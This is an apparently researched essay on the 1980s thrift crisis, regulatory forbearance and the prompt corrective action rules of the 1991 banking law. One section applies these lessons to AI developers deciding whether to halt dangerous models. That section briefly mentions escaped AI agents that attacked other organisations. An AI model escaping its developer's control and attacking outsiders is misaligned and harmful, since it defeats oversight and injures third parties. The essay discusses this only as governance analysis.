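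The insurance fund could not afford to close all the insolvent thrifts. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times what the fund held. Government auditors declared the fund insolvent at the end of 1986. The industry fought proposals to refill it, and in 1987 Congress let it borrow only $10.8 billion, and no more than $3.75 billion in any one year.

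In 1988 the Board finally dealt with 222 thrifts with $116 billion in assets. It was short of cash, so it paid buyers with promissory notes, guarantees and tax breaks, and these deals cost more than closing the thrifts for cash would have. In August 1989 Congress abolished both the Board and the fund and provided $50 billion to finish the job, but that was not enough either. Thrift failures from 1986 to 1995 ultimately cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion and the industry the rest.

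### How much of the cost came from waiting?

Much of that money would have been lost even if supervisors had acted at once. A June 1991 study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) covered 1,130 thrifts whose failures had cost the government money since 1980 or would do so that year. They had been insolvent for an average of 38 months before the government dealt with them, at a total cost of $127 billion in 1990 dollars. The CBO estimated that dealing with each one as soon as it became insolvent would have cost $61 billion, and that delay therefore added $66 billion.

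This method could overstate the cost of waiting, because it leaves out thrifts that became insolvent and then recovered. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study, replied that allowing for these survivors lowered the estimate by only $1.5 billion. At the time, the CBO expected 70% of these survivors to fail eventually.

*Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992) avoided the problem by starting with weak thrifts instead of failed ones. At the end of 1979, 996 of the 4,038 insured thrifts did not meet their capital requirements. Some closed or merged during 1980, and the paper followed the other 952 until July 1992. It estimated that acting in 1980 would have cost $8.4 billion, based on the value of each thrift's loans and deposits at market interest rates and the cost of closing it. By 1992 the government had directly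 closed 361 of these thrifts, which cost $20.3 billion after adjusting for interest to make the two figures comparable. Even on the paper's most pessimistic assumptions, acting in 1980 would have cost only $14.7 billion.

Waiting cost more than acting in 1980 would have, even though most of the 952 thrifts avoided direct closure. Acting then would have cost an average of $8.8 million per thrift, but each thrift that the government later closed cost an average of $56 million in 1980 terms. At those costs, waiting would have saved money only if fewer than about 150 of the 952 had failed.

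DeGennaro and Thomson's estimate could be too high or too low. They didn't account for the possibility that closing almost a quarter of the industry in a single year might have pushed down the price of its loans. But they also left out the cost of 103 thrifts that merged into firms that later failed, and losses at thrifts that were insolvent but still open. They acknowledge that other economists, Benston and Carhill, concluded that forbearance was not costly.

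The result also depends on when the waiting began. The economist Edward Kane estimated that the thrift industry's hidden losses had passed $100 billion by 1982, when interest rates were still near their peak. Closing every insolvent thrift at that point would have made all those losses permanent. Rates then fell sharply, which reduced the losses on old home loans. The officials who had hoped for lower rates got them, but taxpayers still lost money. The officials' worst mistake was to let insolvent thrifts grow and take new risks in the meantime.

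### Lincoln Savings and the Keating Five

In March 1986, supervisors in San Francisco began examining Lincoln Savings, a fast-growing California thrift with many speculative investments. Its owner, Charles Keating, provided more than $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five US senators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel to Probe Senators Who Aided Keating*.

On 2 April 1987, four of the senators met Edwin Gray, who chaired the Bank Board. Gray later testified that they offered to persuade Lincoln to make more home loans if his agency stopped pressing it to give up its riskier investments. The Los Angeles Times' *Five Senators Face Ethics Inquiry Over Lincoln S&L* reported that the senators denied this. Gray also said that they asked him to withdraw a rule limiting such investments, and that he refused (Los Angeles Times, 1989). A week later, all five senators met the San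 Francisco examiners.

The government did not take control of Lincoln until April 1989, two years after the meetings. The failure cost taxpayers $2.6 billion according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), or over $3 billion according to Time's *The Keating Five*. In February 1991 the Senate Ethics Committee found "substantial credible evidence" of misconduct by Alan Cranston, one of the five.

It is harder to show that the senators caused the delay. Gray told the committee that their intervention had hampered him and raised the cost of the bailout (Los Angeles Times, 1990). But he had run the agency while the losses grew, so he had a reason to blame others. He also admitted that he had not protested at the time (*Kept Outrage in Check, Gray Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1990). The CBO's average of 38 months suggests that supervisors were also slow to close thrifts without powerful friends. Lincoln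 is good evidence that a rich owner could get powerful people to argue for delay, but favours to individual thrifts can't explain most of the waiting.

### Why the supervisors waited

Officials had some grounds for hope, because high interest rates had caused the early losses and rates might fall. Many believed that the thrifts were insolvent only "on paper" and that a thrift with enough cash to keep operating should stay open. But even before anyone knew the outcome, waiting for rates to fall was a worse bet than it looked. A thrift is stuck with its old loans when rates rise, but as DeGennaro and Thomson point out, homeowners can refinance when rates fall, so the thrift gains less from a fall than it would have lost from a rise.

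Even a determined supervisor would have lacked the money to close many thrifts at once. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and didn't want to alarm the public with a wave of closures. It preferred promissory notes and other kinds of forbearance, which did not immediately increase the budget deficit. The Bank Board was also short of staff. Its examiners earned an average of $24,775 in 1984, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers, so it pursued only its strongest cases and often compromised on those.

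The industry also had unusual power over its supervisors. Thrifts owned the twelve regional banks whose presidents supervised them, and their trade association had helped write the law on supervision. One of its lobbyists later admitted that the law had "probably" given thrifts too much protection. When the Board tried to restrain the fastest-growing thrifts in 1984, the industry, the administration and important members of Congress opposed it.

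Officials also had personal reasons to keep losses hidden. Kane and Yu argue in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* that the loose accounting "protected the reputations and careers of top officials", because the insurance fund did not have to report what it was likely to owe. Woodward, an economist on the Republican staff of the House Budget Committee, wrote in 1993 that some people favoured forbearance so that the costs would come "on someone else's watch". For example, an official who expects to leave in two years may prefer a loss of $20 billion in five years to a loss of $8 billion today.

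American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says* reported that supervisors were considering another round of leniency in 1991, even after the bailout had begun, and that the chairman of the House Banking Committee asked for the CBO's estimate for that reason.

### Three models of a supervisor who waits

Economists have built models to test which of these pressures could cause delay on their own. In *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor model fear of blame. In their model, the public can't see how well a supervisor monitors banks, so it takes a closure as a sign that the supervisor missed earlier trouble. A supervisor who cares about its reputation therefore closes fewer banks than it should. Banks expect this leniency and take more risk.

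*A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (George Mailath and Loretta Mester, 1994) reaches a similar result without assuming that the supervisor cares about its reputation. The supervisor wants banks to believe that it will close any that make risky loans. But once a bank has made them, closing it is costly and the loans may still turn out well, so the supervisor leaves the bank open if that is cheaper. The bank can foresee this and makes the risky loans. The supervisor has the same problem as the government that promised never to protect houses on a flood plain.

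In *Too Many to Fail*, from 2007, Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer argue that if one bank fails, a healthy bank can buy it, but if many fail together, the survivors don't have enough money to buy them all, so the supervisor finds it cheaper to rescue some. A bank is therefore more likely to be rescued if it fails at the same time as others, which gives banks a reason to make the same kinds of loans. This effect is stronger for small banks, since a large bank can expect a rescue even if it fails alone. The thrift industry of 1982 had the shortage of buyers that the paper describes. Its capital had fallen to 0.5% of its assets, so few thrifts were strong enough to buy the insolvent ones.

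These models imply different remedies. If supervisors wait because they fear blame, giving the decision to someone who did not oversee the bank before it got into trouble could help. That would do little in Mailath and Mester's model, where even an official with no reputation at stake would prefer to wait. The supervisor in that model needs a way to bind itself in advance, which Congress tried to provide in 1991 with prompt corrective action. The problem Acharya and Yorulmazer describe is harder to solve with a rule for individual banks, because a supervisor that follows the rule during a crisis may have to close a large part of the industry.

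### Evidence from elections, weak banking systems and rotating examiners

The thrift crisis was a single episode with many causes, so it can't show how much each one mattered. In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç isolated one of them, electoral politics. They followed large private banks in 21 emerging-market countries during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years, and governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its licence before an election than after one.

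This is fairly strong evidence of political delay, because most elections follow a calendar that does not depend on any particular bank's health. The result also held when Brown and Dinç accounted for early elections, which a banking crisis might prompt, and for the state of the economy and the condition of each bank. They concluded that politics explains much of why bank failures within a country come in clusters.

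In a second study, *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), Brown and Dinç used the same 21 countries to test the idea behind Acharya and Yorulmazer's model. Governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the country's other banks were weak, and the effect was stronger when the government had a large budget deficit. The deficit result suggests that a shortage of money causes delay well beyond the case of the American thrifts. However, governments in emerging markets may control their supervisors more directly than governments elsewhere, so either effect could be larger or smaller in the US.

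*Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study of American banks by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses a cleaner comparison. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule set in advance. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Because the schedule determines who visits, a difference in the ratings probably comes from the examiners, not the bank.

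Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades when they returned, upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loan quality and held more capital under federal examiners, which suggests that stricter supervision changed how banks behaved. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures, although other differences between states could explain some of that.

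Agarwal and colleagues also looked at why state examiners were lenient. The examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks. A supervisor can therefore be too lenient without being corrupt, because it cares about local borrowers and jobs. Lowering a rating is less drastic than closing a bank, so an examiner who hesitates to lower a rating will probably also hesitate to recommend a closure.

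### When waiting worked

Forbearance has sometimes succeeded, and a rule that bans it will close some firms that would have recovered. When interest rates fell in 1983, many thrifts that had kept to ordinary home loans became profitable again. But recovery was rarer among thrifts that were already insolvent. DeGennaro and Thomson cite a government study of 222 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, and only 25 of those had capital above 3% of assets.

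Mutual savings banks are a better case for waiting. They made home loans similar to the thrifts' and suffered similar losses when interest rates rose, but the FDIC insured most of them. The FDIC let some operate with too little capital and gave them certificates that counted as capital while they recovered. Some later failed after poor investments, but those failures cost a small fraction of what the thrifts' did.

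The FDIC had enough money to close the worst savings banks, so it could choose which ones to be patient with. It also relied less on misleading accounts and limited how fast the remaining banks could grow, so an insolvent savings bank could wait for interest rates to fall but could not easily double in size in the meantime.

By 1982, large American banks had lent more than their entire capital to developing countries, many of which could not repay on time. Here too, supervisors let the banks delay recording their full losses. The banks used several years of profits to build up reserves and could then absorb the losses. Recording them immediately might have made several of the country's largest banks insolvent at the same time. Waiting avoided a disaster that many people feared, though we can't know whether tougher supervision would have worked better.

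In each of these cases, the banks faced a shock that might pass, had little opportunity to gamble on a large scale, and either earned profits from other business or could expect to profit when interest rates fell. In some theoretical models, a supervisor that can recognise such cases should wait. But officials also thought they were looking at such a case when they left insolvent thrifts open in 1982. Tight limits on what a weak bank can do while it stays open are valuable partly because they reduce the losses when a supervisor misjudges a case.

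### Which of these pressures does an AI developer share?

Like a bank supervisor, a developer deciding whether to halt its own model hopes the problem will go away, since a test might have overstated the danger or better safeguards might arrive soon. But this hope is a weaker reason to continue with a model than to leave a bank open. Lower interest rates can rescue a bank while everybody waits, but a dangerous model becomes safer only if somebody works on it, which they can often do during a halt. A halt is also easier to reverse than a bank closure. OpenAI restarted its largest training run after three weeks, whereas a bank that has closed and sold its loans can't easily reopen. A developer can therefore halt a model on weaker evidence than a supervisor would need to close a bank.

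The Bank Board could close a thrift only if its insurance fund could repay the depositors, while a developer only needs enough money to get through a period of lower revenue. Anthropic has enough cash to pause for some months, but its computing contracts could make a long halt harder and harder to afford, as happened with thrift closures.

Closing a bank made its supervisor look careless, but declaring Astra Critical was also good advertising for OpenAI. Admitting that a model is misaligned is less flattering, because it suggests that the company trained it badly. If Boot and Thakor are right about supervisors' fear of blame, developers should be more open about dangerous abilities than about dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's disclosures about its escaped agents are evidence against this, although attacks on other organisations would have been hard to hide.

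Developers also have less reason than bank supervisors to leave a problem for their successors. Founders often stay for many years and own a large share of the company, so they are likely to be there when the harm occurs. But they are just as likely to be there to collect the profits, so their staying helps only if they expect to suffer from the harm as well.

The conflict of interest is much worse for a developer. Keating had to ask senators to put his case to Gray, and Gray could refuse. At an AI company, the chief executive is responsible for revenue, and so has the thrift owner's reason to gamble, but is also responsible for the final decision on whether to halt a model.

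If several developers reach a threshold around the same time, a government might hesitate to stop them all, as governments did with failing banks in Brown and Dinç's study. The US government did restrict both Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026, but a long halt across the industry would be a much larger sacrifice.

A developer can also change its own measure of danger, as the Bank Board did when it loosened the definition of capital. Economists could still remove the goodwill from the thrifts' financial reports and count 695 insolvent firms, compared with 71 under the Board's rules. If a developer raises a capability threshold or changes a test, outsiders often can't run the old test on an unreleased model, so they may never learn how many models would have failed it.

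## How does prompt corrective action force a supervisor to act?

Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act in December 1991, when bank failures were threatening to bankrupt the FDIC. The Act's prompt corrective action rules sort banks into five categories by capital ratio and set required steps for each. Once a bank reaches the lowest category, its supervisor has 90 days to close it or explain in writing why another course would be better. The supervisor must now justify keeping a very weak bank open, rather than justify closing it as in the 1980s.

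### The proposal behind the law

The idea came from two American economists, George Benston and George Kaufman, who proposed what they called structured early intervention and resolution in *Risk and solvency regulation of depository institutions* (1988). A company that borrows from a bank usually has to accept conditions that tighten if its finances deteriorate, long before it goes bankrupt. Insured depositors have little reason to impose such conditions on the bank itself, so Benston and Kaufman wanted the supervisor to do it for them, at capital ratios that everyone knew in advance.

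They gave these ratios as examples, according to their later *FDICIA After Five Years* (Benston and Kaufman, 1997), whose title uses the initials of the 1991 act:

- Above 10%, the supervisor would do little more than check for false reports, fraud and recklessness.
- Between 6% and 10%, it could restrict the bank's growth, stop its dividends or demand a plan for raising capital.
- Between 3% and 6%, it would have to impose harsher restrictions.
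- Below 3%, it would have to sell, merge or liquidate the bank quickly.

A bank just below 3% still has more assets than debts, so closing it should cost the insurance fund nothing, and the owners would get back whatever was left. Benston and Kaufman expected most owners to raise money or sell the bank before regulators closed it.

They designed the rule for supervisors as much as for bankers. In their view, most studies of the crisis had blamed bankers who gambled with insured deposits and overlooked the supervisors who let them. A supervisor who had to close a bank at a fixed point could not give in to the bank's friends in Congress, and a banker who knew this would have less reason to gamble. Benston kept this view even though his own 1994 study with Carhill was more favorable to forbearance.

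### What Congress and the supervisors weakened

The Senate considered a version of the proposal in 1990 but did not pass it. The Treasury then recommended the approach, and Congress adopted it at the end of 1991. Bank supervisors opposed it more than anyone else because it reduced their power, and they won several concessions. Congress lengthened the time before a supervisor must close a bank, allowed limited waivers, and left supervisors to set most of the ratios. It also softened a penalty on the Federal Reserve for lending to banks that later failed, so that the Fed would lose a little interest instead of sharing in the losses.

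Congress set limits only on the ratio that defines the lowest category. The U.S. Code requires supervisors to set it between 2% of total assets and 65% of the minimum leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets). That minimum is 4% for most banks, so supervisors could have chosen anything from 2% to 2.6%, and they chose 2%. To close banks at 3%, as Benston and Kaufman had suggested, they would first have had to raise the minimum to about 4.6%.

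Benston and Kaufman also wanted banks to report the market value of their assets. Congress asked for this only as far as it was "feasible and practical", and supervisors soon decided it was neither. The lack of market values probably matters more than the difference between 2% and 3%. A bank that reaches the closing point with recorded capital of 2% is already insolvent if its assets would sell for 3% less than their recorded value. Benston and Kaufman thought many banks, perhaps most, would be insolvent at market prices by the time they reached that point.

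They were judging changes to their own plan, so they had reason to blame the supervisors for its shortcomings. But the ratios were easy to meet. At the end of 1996, only 1.5% of commercial banks fell short of the top category.

### The five categories

The table shows the current ratios for national banks, from *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations. The three risk-based ratios count safer assets at less than their full value. For example, if a type of loan counts at 50%, a $100 loan adds only $50 to the asset total. The three ratios also differ in what counts as capital. The common equity ratio uses the strictest definition, and the total capital ratio also includes some kinds of long-term debt.

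| Category | Leverage ratio | Common equity, risk-based | Tier 1 capital, risk-based | Total capital, risk-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 6.5% or more | 8% or more | 10% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 4.5% or more | 6% or more | 8% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 4.5% | Below 6% | Below 8% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 3% | Below 4% | Below 6% |
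| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | – | – | – |

A bank must meet every ratio to stay in either of the top two categories. The largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio of 3%. The test for the lowest category uses tangible equity, which excludes goodwill, so a bank could not avoid that category through the accounting that hid the insolvency of so many thrifts in the 1980s.

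Only Congress can lower the 2% floor, but supervisors can loosen the other ratios. Small banks may use a single leverage ratio to qualify as well capitalised. In April 2026 the agencies lowered the required ratio from 9% to 8% and extended the time a bank can spend below it from two quarters to four, as the law firm Orrick reported in *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026). The lowest requirement Congress allows for this ratio is 8%, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks (OCC, 2026).

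The steps become harsher from one category to the next:

| Category | Required | Optional for the supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | The bank may not pay a dividend or management fee that would leave it undercapitalised | Treat an unsafe bank as adequately capitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | The same, and the bank needs FDIC approval to take brokered deposits (those gathered by an intermediary) | Treat an unsafe bank as undercapitalised |
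| Undercapitalised | The bank submits a capital restoration plan, limits its growth, takes no brokered deposits, and gets approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business | Any step from the next category, if necessary |
| Significantly undercapitalised | All of the above; the supervisor takes at least one further step, such as ordering the bank to raise capital; senior executives need approval for bonuses and raises | Replace managers, shrink the bank, or appoint a receiver if the bank fails to carry out its plan or raise capital |
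| Critically undercapitalised | All of the above; the FDIC restricts the bank's activities; payments on subordinated debt stop after 60 days; the supervisor appoints a receiver or conservator within 90 days | Take another course, with the FDIC's agreement and written reasons |

A receiver, normally the FDIC, takes over a failed bank and sells it or winds it up. A conservator runs the bank in the meantime. Subordinated debt is debt that a bank repays only after its other debts.

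Several of these steps would have stopped what insolvent thrifts did in the 1980s. Empire Savings could not have grown so fast if it had needed an approved plan and a rising capital ratio to grow at all. A supervisor can also stop a weak bank from outbidding its neighbours for deposits, as the Texas thrifts did. A critically undercapitalised bank needs the FDIC's permission to make a material change in its accounting methods.

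The limits on dividends and growth are automatic triggers that bind the bank without any decision by the supervisor. For most of the harsher steps, the supervisor can choose how to act but has much less choice about whether to.

### From 6% to 1.8%

The table shows the steps in order for a bank that starts with assets of 1,000 and equity of 60. Each loss reduces both by the same amount. For simplicity, the example uses only equity divided by assets, though a real bank could drop a category sooner on one of the risk-based ratios. The last column shows how much new capital the bank would need to get back to 4%.

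| Loss | Assets | Equity | Ratio | Category | New capital needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| – | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | Well capitalised | – |
| 15 | 985 | 45 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised | – |
| 10 | 975 | 35 | 3.6% | Undercapitalised | 4.2 |
| 10 | 965 | 25 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised | 14.2 |
| 8 | 957 | 17 | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalised | 22.2 |

When the bank's ratio is 6%, the supervisor has no special duty, and the bank could pay its owners a dividend of up to about 20.8 before the ratio fell below 4%. At 4.6%, the supervisor still doesn't have to intervene, but the largest dividend the bank could pay without falling below 4% has shrunk to about 5.8.

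At 3.6%, the supervisor must monitor the bank closely and require a capital restoration plan, generally within 45 days. The supervisor then generally has 60 days to accept or reject the plan. It may accept only a plan that rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed, and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. If another company controls the bank, that company must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets (about 49 here). The bank could still recover fairly easily by raising 4.2 of new capital, or by selling 100 of its assets at their recorded value and using the money to repay depositors.

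At 2.6%, the supervisor must take at least one action from a longer list. It must order the bank to sell shares or merge, limit its dealings with affiliated companies, and cap the interest it pays on deposits, unless it determines that a particular step would not help. It may also order an election for a new board or dismiss directors and senior executives. It can dismiss only people who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised. This protects people recently brought in to fix the problem. A dismissed executive can appeal, but must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank.

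At 1.8%, the 90 days begin. The bank now needs 22.2 of new capital, which is more than its remaining equity, so investors are unlikely to provide it. The bank is still solvent on paper, but it would be insolvent if its assets sold for 2% less than their recorded value.

A real bank can skip most of these steps. On 23 December 2024 the FDIC learned that Pulaski Savings Bank, a small Chicago bank, had at least $6.9 million of unresolved transactions. Four days later it told the bank it was critically undercapitalised, and Illinois closed the bank on 17 January 2025, well within the 90 days. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *In-Depth Review of Pulaski Savings Bank* (2026), at least $20.7 million of customers' deposits were missing from the bank's main records. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $28.4 million, or 62% of the bank's assets. Examiners had criticised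 the bank's management since 2017, but the capital rules could not force a closure until somebody found the missing deposits.

### How long can a supervisor still wait?

A supervisor that wants to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open has lawful ways to do so. If the bank enters that category on 1 January, the law works as follows:

- **By 1 April**, after 90 days, the supervisor must appoint a receiver, or a conservator if the FDIC agrees. It may take another course only if it determines, with the FDIC's agreement, that this would better limit the insurance fund's long-term losses. It must document why.
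- **Every 90 days after that decision**, the permission expires. The supervisor must appoint a receiver or conservator unless it makes a new determination on the same terms.
- **From October to December**, the first calendar quarter to begin after 270 days, the bank's average ratio decides. If the bank is critically undercapitalised on average over the quarter, the supervisor must appoint a receiver, and a conservator or a written explanation is no longer enough.

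After that, the supervisor can make an exception only if it determines, again with the FDIC's agreement, that the bank has positive net worth, has substantially complied with an approved plan requiring consistent improvement, is profitable or has a sustainable upward trend in earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The head of the supervising agency and the chair of the FDIC must also certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

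A supervisor determined to delay can therefore wait about a year without using the final exception, if it justifies the delay in writing about four times. That is a long time for a bank with almost no capital to stay open, but the insolvent thrifts in the CBO's study stayed open about three times as long on average.

Requiring the FDIC to agree to a delay is a real check when another agency supervises the bank, because the FDIC's insurance fund pays if the bank fails. The check is weaker for the many state-chartered banks that the FDIC supervises itself, because the FDIC then both proposes and approves the delay.

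Supervisors have more freedom before a bank reaches the lowest category. They judge whether a plan is realistic, and the deadlines for plans apply only "generally". When they must act against a significantly undercapitalised bank, they can choose a step outside the listed actions that they think would work better. The 90-day period does not start for a bank that stays at 2.1%.

Supervisors can also be stricter than the ratios require. After giving a bank notice and a chance for a hearing, a supervisor that finds the bank unsafe or unsound can treat it much as if it were one category lower. But the supervisor can't move a bank into the lowest category this way, so only the bank's capital ratio can start the 90 days. Supervisors still keep their other legal powers to close a badly run bank.

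### The duty to choose the cheapest way out

A supervisor could escape the closing rule if the FDIC gave a weak bank enough money to lift its ratio above 2%. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) explains that the FDIC sometimes kept troubled banks open in the 1980s with money or guarantees. The 1991 act therefore also requires the FDIC to protect insured depositors in whatever way costs its fund least. Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC must compare the alternatives, document its assumptions about matters such as interest rates and asset sales, and keep the record for at least five years.

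Since 1995 the FDIC has also been unable to protect deposits above the insurance limit, now $250,000, or a bank's other creditors if doing so would increase the fund's losses. Large depositors and lenders therefore have a reason to watch a bank's condition and withdraw their money before it fails. Their caution presses the bank to hold more capital, even if its supervisor is lenient.

The FDIC may use a method other than the cheapest when the wider financial system is threatened. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then determine that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that a different response would reduce the harm. The FDIC must recover any loss through a special charge on the industry, and the Government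 Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviews the decision.

Officials have invoked this exception six times, five of them during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. They used it to help Citigroup while the bank was still open, the kind of rescue the 1991 act had tried to limit. In 2010 Congress restricted the exception to banks already in receivership. Officials used it again in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, and the FDIC protected uninsured depositors at an estimated cost of $16.7 billion. The exception changed who bore the losses, but both banks still closed.

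A housing law that took effect in July 2026 makes the exception more awkward for supervisors to use. According to *21st Century ROAD to Housing Bill Becomes Law* (Jaarda, 2026), the failed bank's supervisor must report to Congress within 90 days and again within 210 days, disclosing its examination reports, its communications with the bank and details of mismanagement.

The duty to minimise cost can also force officials into a choice they would otherwise avoid, because a rule strict enough to prevent bad exceptions will sometimes prevent good ones too. Kress argues in *"Least-Cost" Resolution* that the duty left the FDIC little choice but to sell First Republic, which failed in 2023, to JPMorgan, already the country's largest bank. Critics complained that the sale reduced competition and worsened the "too big to fail" problem.

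### Public review of costly failures

If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the supervisor's inspector general, an internal watchdog, must investigate and write a report within six months. The report has to explain why the bank's problems caused such a large loss, review how the supervisor applied prompt corrective action, and recommend how to prevent another such loss. Anyone can request a copy, and the agency may not black out passages on the grounds that they reveal its internal deliberations or come from bank examinations.

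For smaller losses, the inspector general decides whether unusual circumstances justify a full review. Pulaski's failure qualified because of the high loss rate and the missing deposits. The review found that the FDIC had followed the prompt corrective action rules. The chief executive was also chief financial officer and chief credit officer, but the review found that examiners had never formally labelled this person a "dominant official", a label that requires closer attention.

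Reviewers can criticise leniency directly. After Republic First failed, the consulting firm Sikich advised the FDIC to set up a formal process for any case where it replaces a strong action with a weaker one, according to American Banker's *FDIC softened stance toward troubled bank, postmortem finds*. The FDIC agreed to consider the advice, but emphasised that the bank had failed because it would have had to sell securities at a loss.

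These reviews make delay riskier for a supervisor. They should also weaken the fear of blame in Boot and Thakor's model, because a review shows the public what the supervisor knew and when. If the supervisor closes a bank early enough to keep the loss small, it will probably avoid a full review, or at least be able to defend its conduct in one.

The law does not fine a supervisor for missing a deadline, so the pressure to act depends largely on how much officials mind being criticized in a review. Reviews also miss some bad decisions, because nobody has to investigate if a supervisor leaves a hopeless bank open and it recovers by luck. Congress also weakened the review requirement when failures were common. Until 2010, a loss usually counted as material if it exceeded the greater of $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets. Congress raised the figure to $200 million for 2010 and 2011, then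 lowered it in stages to $50 million.

### What would carry over to other thresholds?

Much of this design could work for thresholds unrelated to capital. Graduated steps make it easier for a supervisor to start, because stopping a bank's growth is far less drastic than closing the bank. They also give the bank time to recover, and if it doesn't, the supervisor has already put the problem on record. Deadlines are useful because a supervisor can otherwise put off acting without ever deciding to, by waiting for another quarter's results. Once the 90-day deadline passes, waiting longer requires a decision that somebody has to defend.

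The most important feature is probably that the enforcer doesn't own the bank it may have to close. A failing bank's owners would rarely choose to close it, and they could extend any deadline they set themselves. But the Bank Board was independent of the thrifts' owners and still loosened its own measure of capital. The 1991 act guards against this by fixing the 2% floor in law and requiring the agreement of the FDIC, which has to pay for failures.

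Officials might ignore a threshold without exceptions in its first crisis, because they would be under enormous pressure to do so. Prompt corrective action allows exceptions but makes them inconvenient. Most of them expire, and the last one requires two named officials to certify that the bank will survive. If the bank then fails at a large cost, an inspector general will examine that decision and publish the findings.

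## Did mandatory action make supervisors close failing banks sooner?

Mandatory action probably made supervisors close failing banks sooner, but not soon enough to save the insurance fund much on each failure. In the crisis that began in 2007, supervisors usually closed small banks while their books still showed a little capital. In the late 1980s, they had often waited until the books showed a deficit. But the fund lost a larger share of a typical failed bank's assets than it had before the 1991 law, because by the time the bank closed, those assets were worth far less than their recorded value.

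### Rising capital in the early 1990s

Banks had a year to prepare, since the capital categories took effect only in December 1992. At the end of 1991, 388 commercial banks with about 11% of the industry's assets had too little capital to reach the top two categories. That number fell to 142 a year later and to 48 by the end of 1993. Some of these banks had failed, but equity across the industry also rose from 6.75% to 8.01% of assets.

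Aggarwal and Jacques (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, tried to work out how much of this the law had caused. They followed 2,552 banks with at least $100 million in assets and used 1991 as the comparison year. Their model accounted for each bank's size and income, and allowed for banks changing their capital and risk together. In 1992 and 1993, banks below the top category generally raised their capital ratios more than banks in the same position had in 1991. They also moved towards safer assets, though the results for bad loans were less clear. *The impact of FDICIA and prompt corrective action on bank capital* (2001), by the same researchers, also found that banks had raised their capital ratios.

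It is hard to credit the law alone. Cecchetti (1998), in *Commentary*, pointed out that the Basel accord, an international agreement on bank capital, also took effect in the US in 1992. Banks had just taken heavy losses on property loans, too, and would have wanted to rebuild their capital anyway. Investors press weak banks to raise money whether or not a supervisor does. One comparison year can't separate these causes, and Aggarwal and Jacques gave a similar warning about their own results.

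### Would the triggers have helped in New England?

Few banks failed in the years after 1993, so economists had to test the triggers on earlier bank troubles. In *Will Legislated Early Intervention Prevent the Next Banking Crisis?*, Peek and Rosengren (1996) asked what the law would have done in New England, where a property slump had ruined many banks a few years earlier. They concluded that it would have had "little, if any, effect".

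In a companion article, Peek and Rosengren checked when each of the 77 New England banks that failed between 1988 and 1994 would have crossed various thresholds. They compared the leverage ratio with examiners' ratings, where 5 is the worst.

| Possible trigger | Failed banks that crossed it | Crossed it more than a year before failing | All banks that crossed it, including survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
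| Examiners' rating of 4 or worse | 75 | 58 | 224 |
| Leverage ratio below 5% | 77 | 55 | 183 |
| Leverage ratio below 4% (undercapitalised under the law) | 75 | 40 | 136 |

The law's 4% trigger would therefore have given more than a year's warning at about half of the failed banks. That warning has some value, but examiners usually knew already that these banks were in trouble. Of the 136 banks that fell below 4%, examiners had already given 78 a rating of 4 or worse, and they downgraded another 25 in the same quarter. They also tended to impose formal restrictions on weak banks before capital fell that low.

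Earlier triggers would have applied to more banks that survived. A rating of 4 would have triggered mandatory action at 149 banks that didn't fail in those years, compared with 61 for the 4% ratio. But some of those banks may have survived because examiners stepped in, so we can't count them all as false alarms.

A high capital ratio before the slump did not protect banks much either. In *How Well Capitalized Are Well-Capitalized Banks?*, Peek and Rosengren found that many of the New England banks that failed or needed substantial intervention had been well capitalised before the trouble began.

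I think the law could still have been useful, despite the evidence from New England. Peek and Rosengren held the banks' behaviour fixed, but a bank that knew about the 4% line might have raised capital to stay above it. New England's examiners also seem to have acted fairly early, whereas Congress wrote the law for more reluctant supervisors, like the Bank Board.

### What happened to weak banks after 2007

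The law met its first serious test in the financial crisis. Congress ordered a review, and GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) covered every bank that became undercapitalised or failed between January 2006 and September 2010. In that time 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories:

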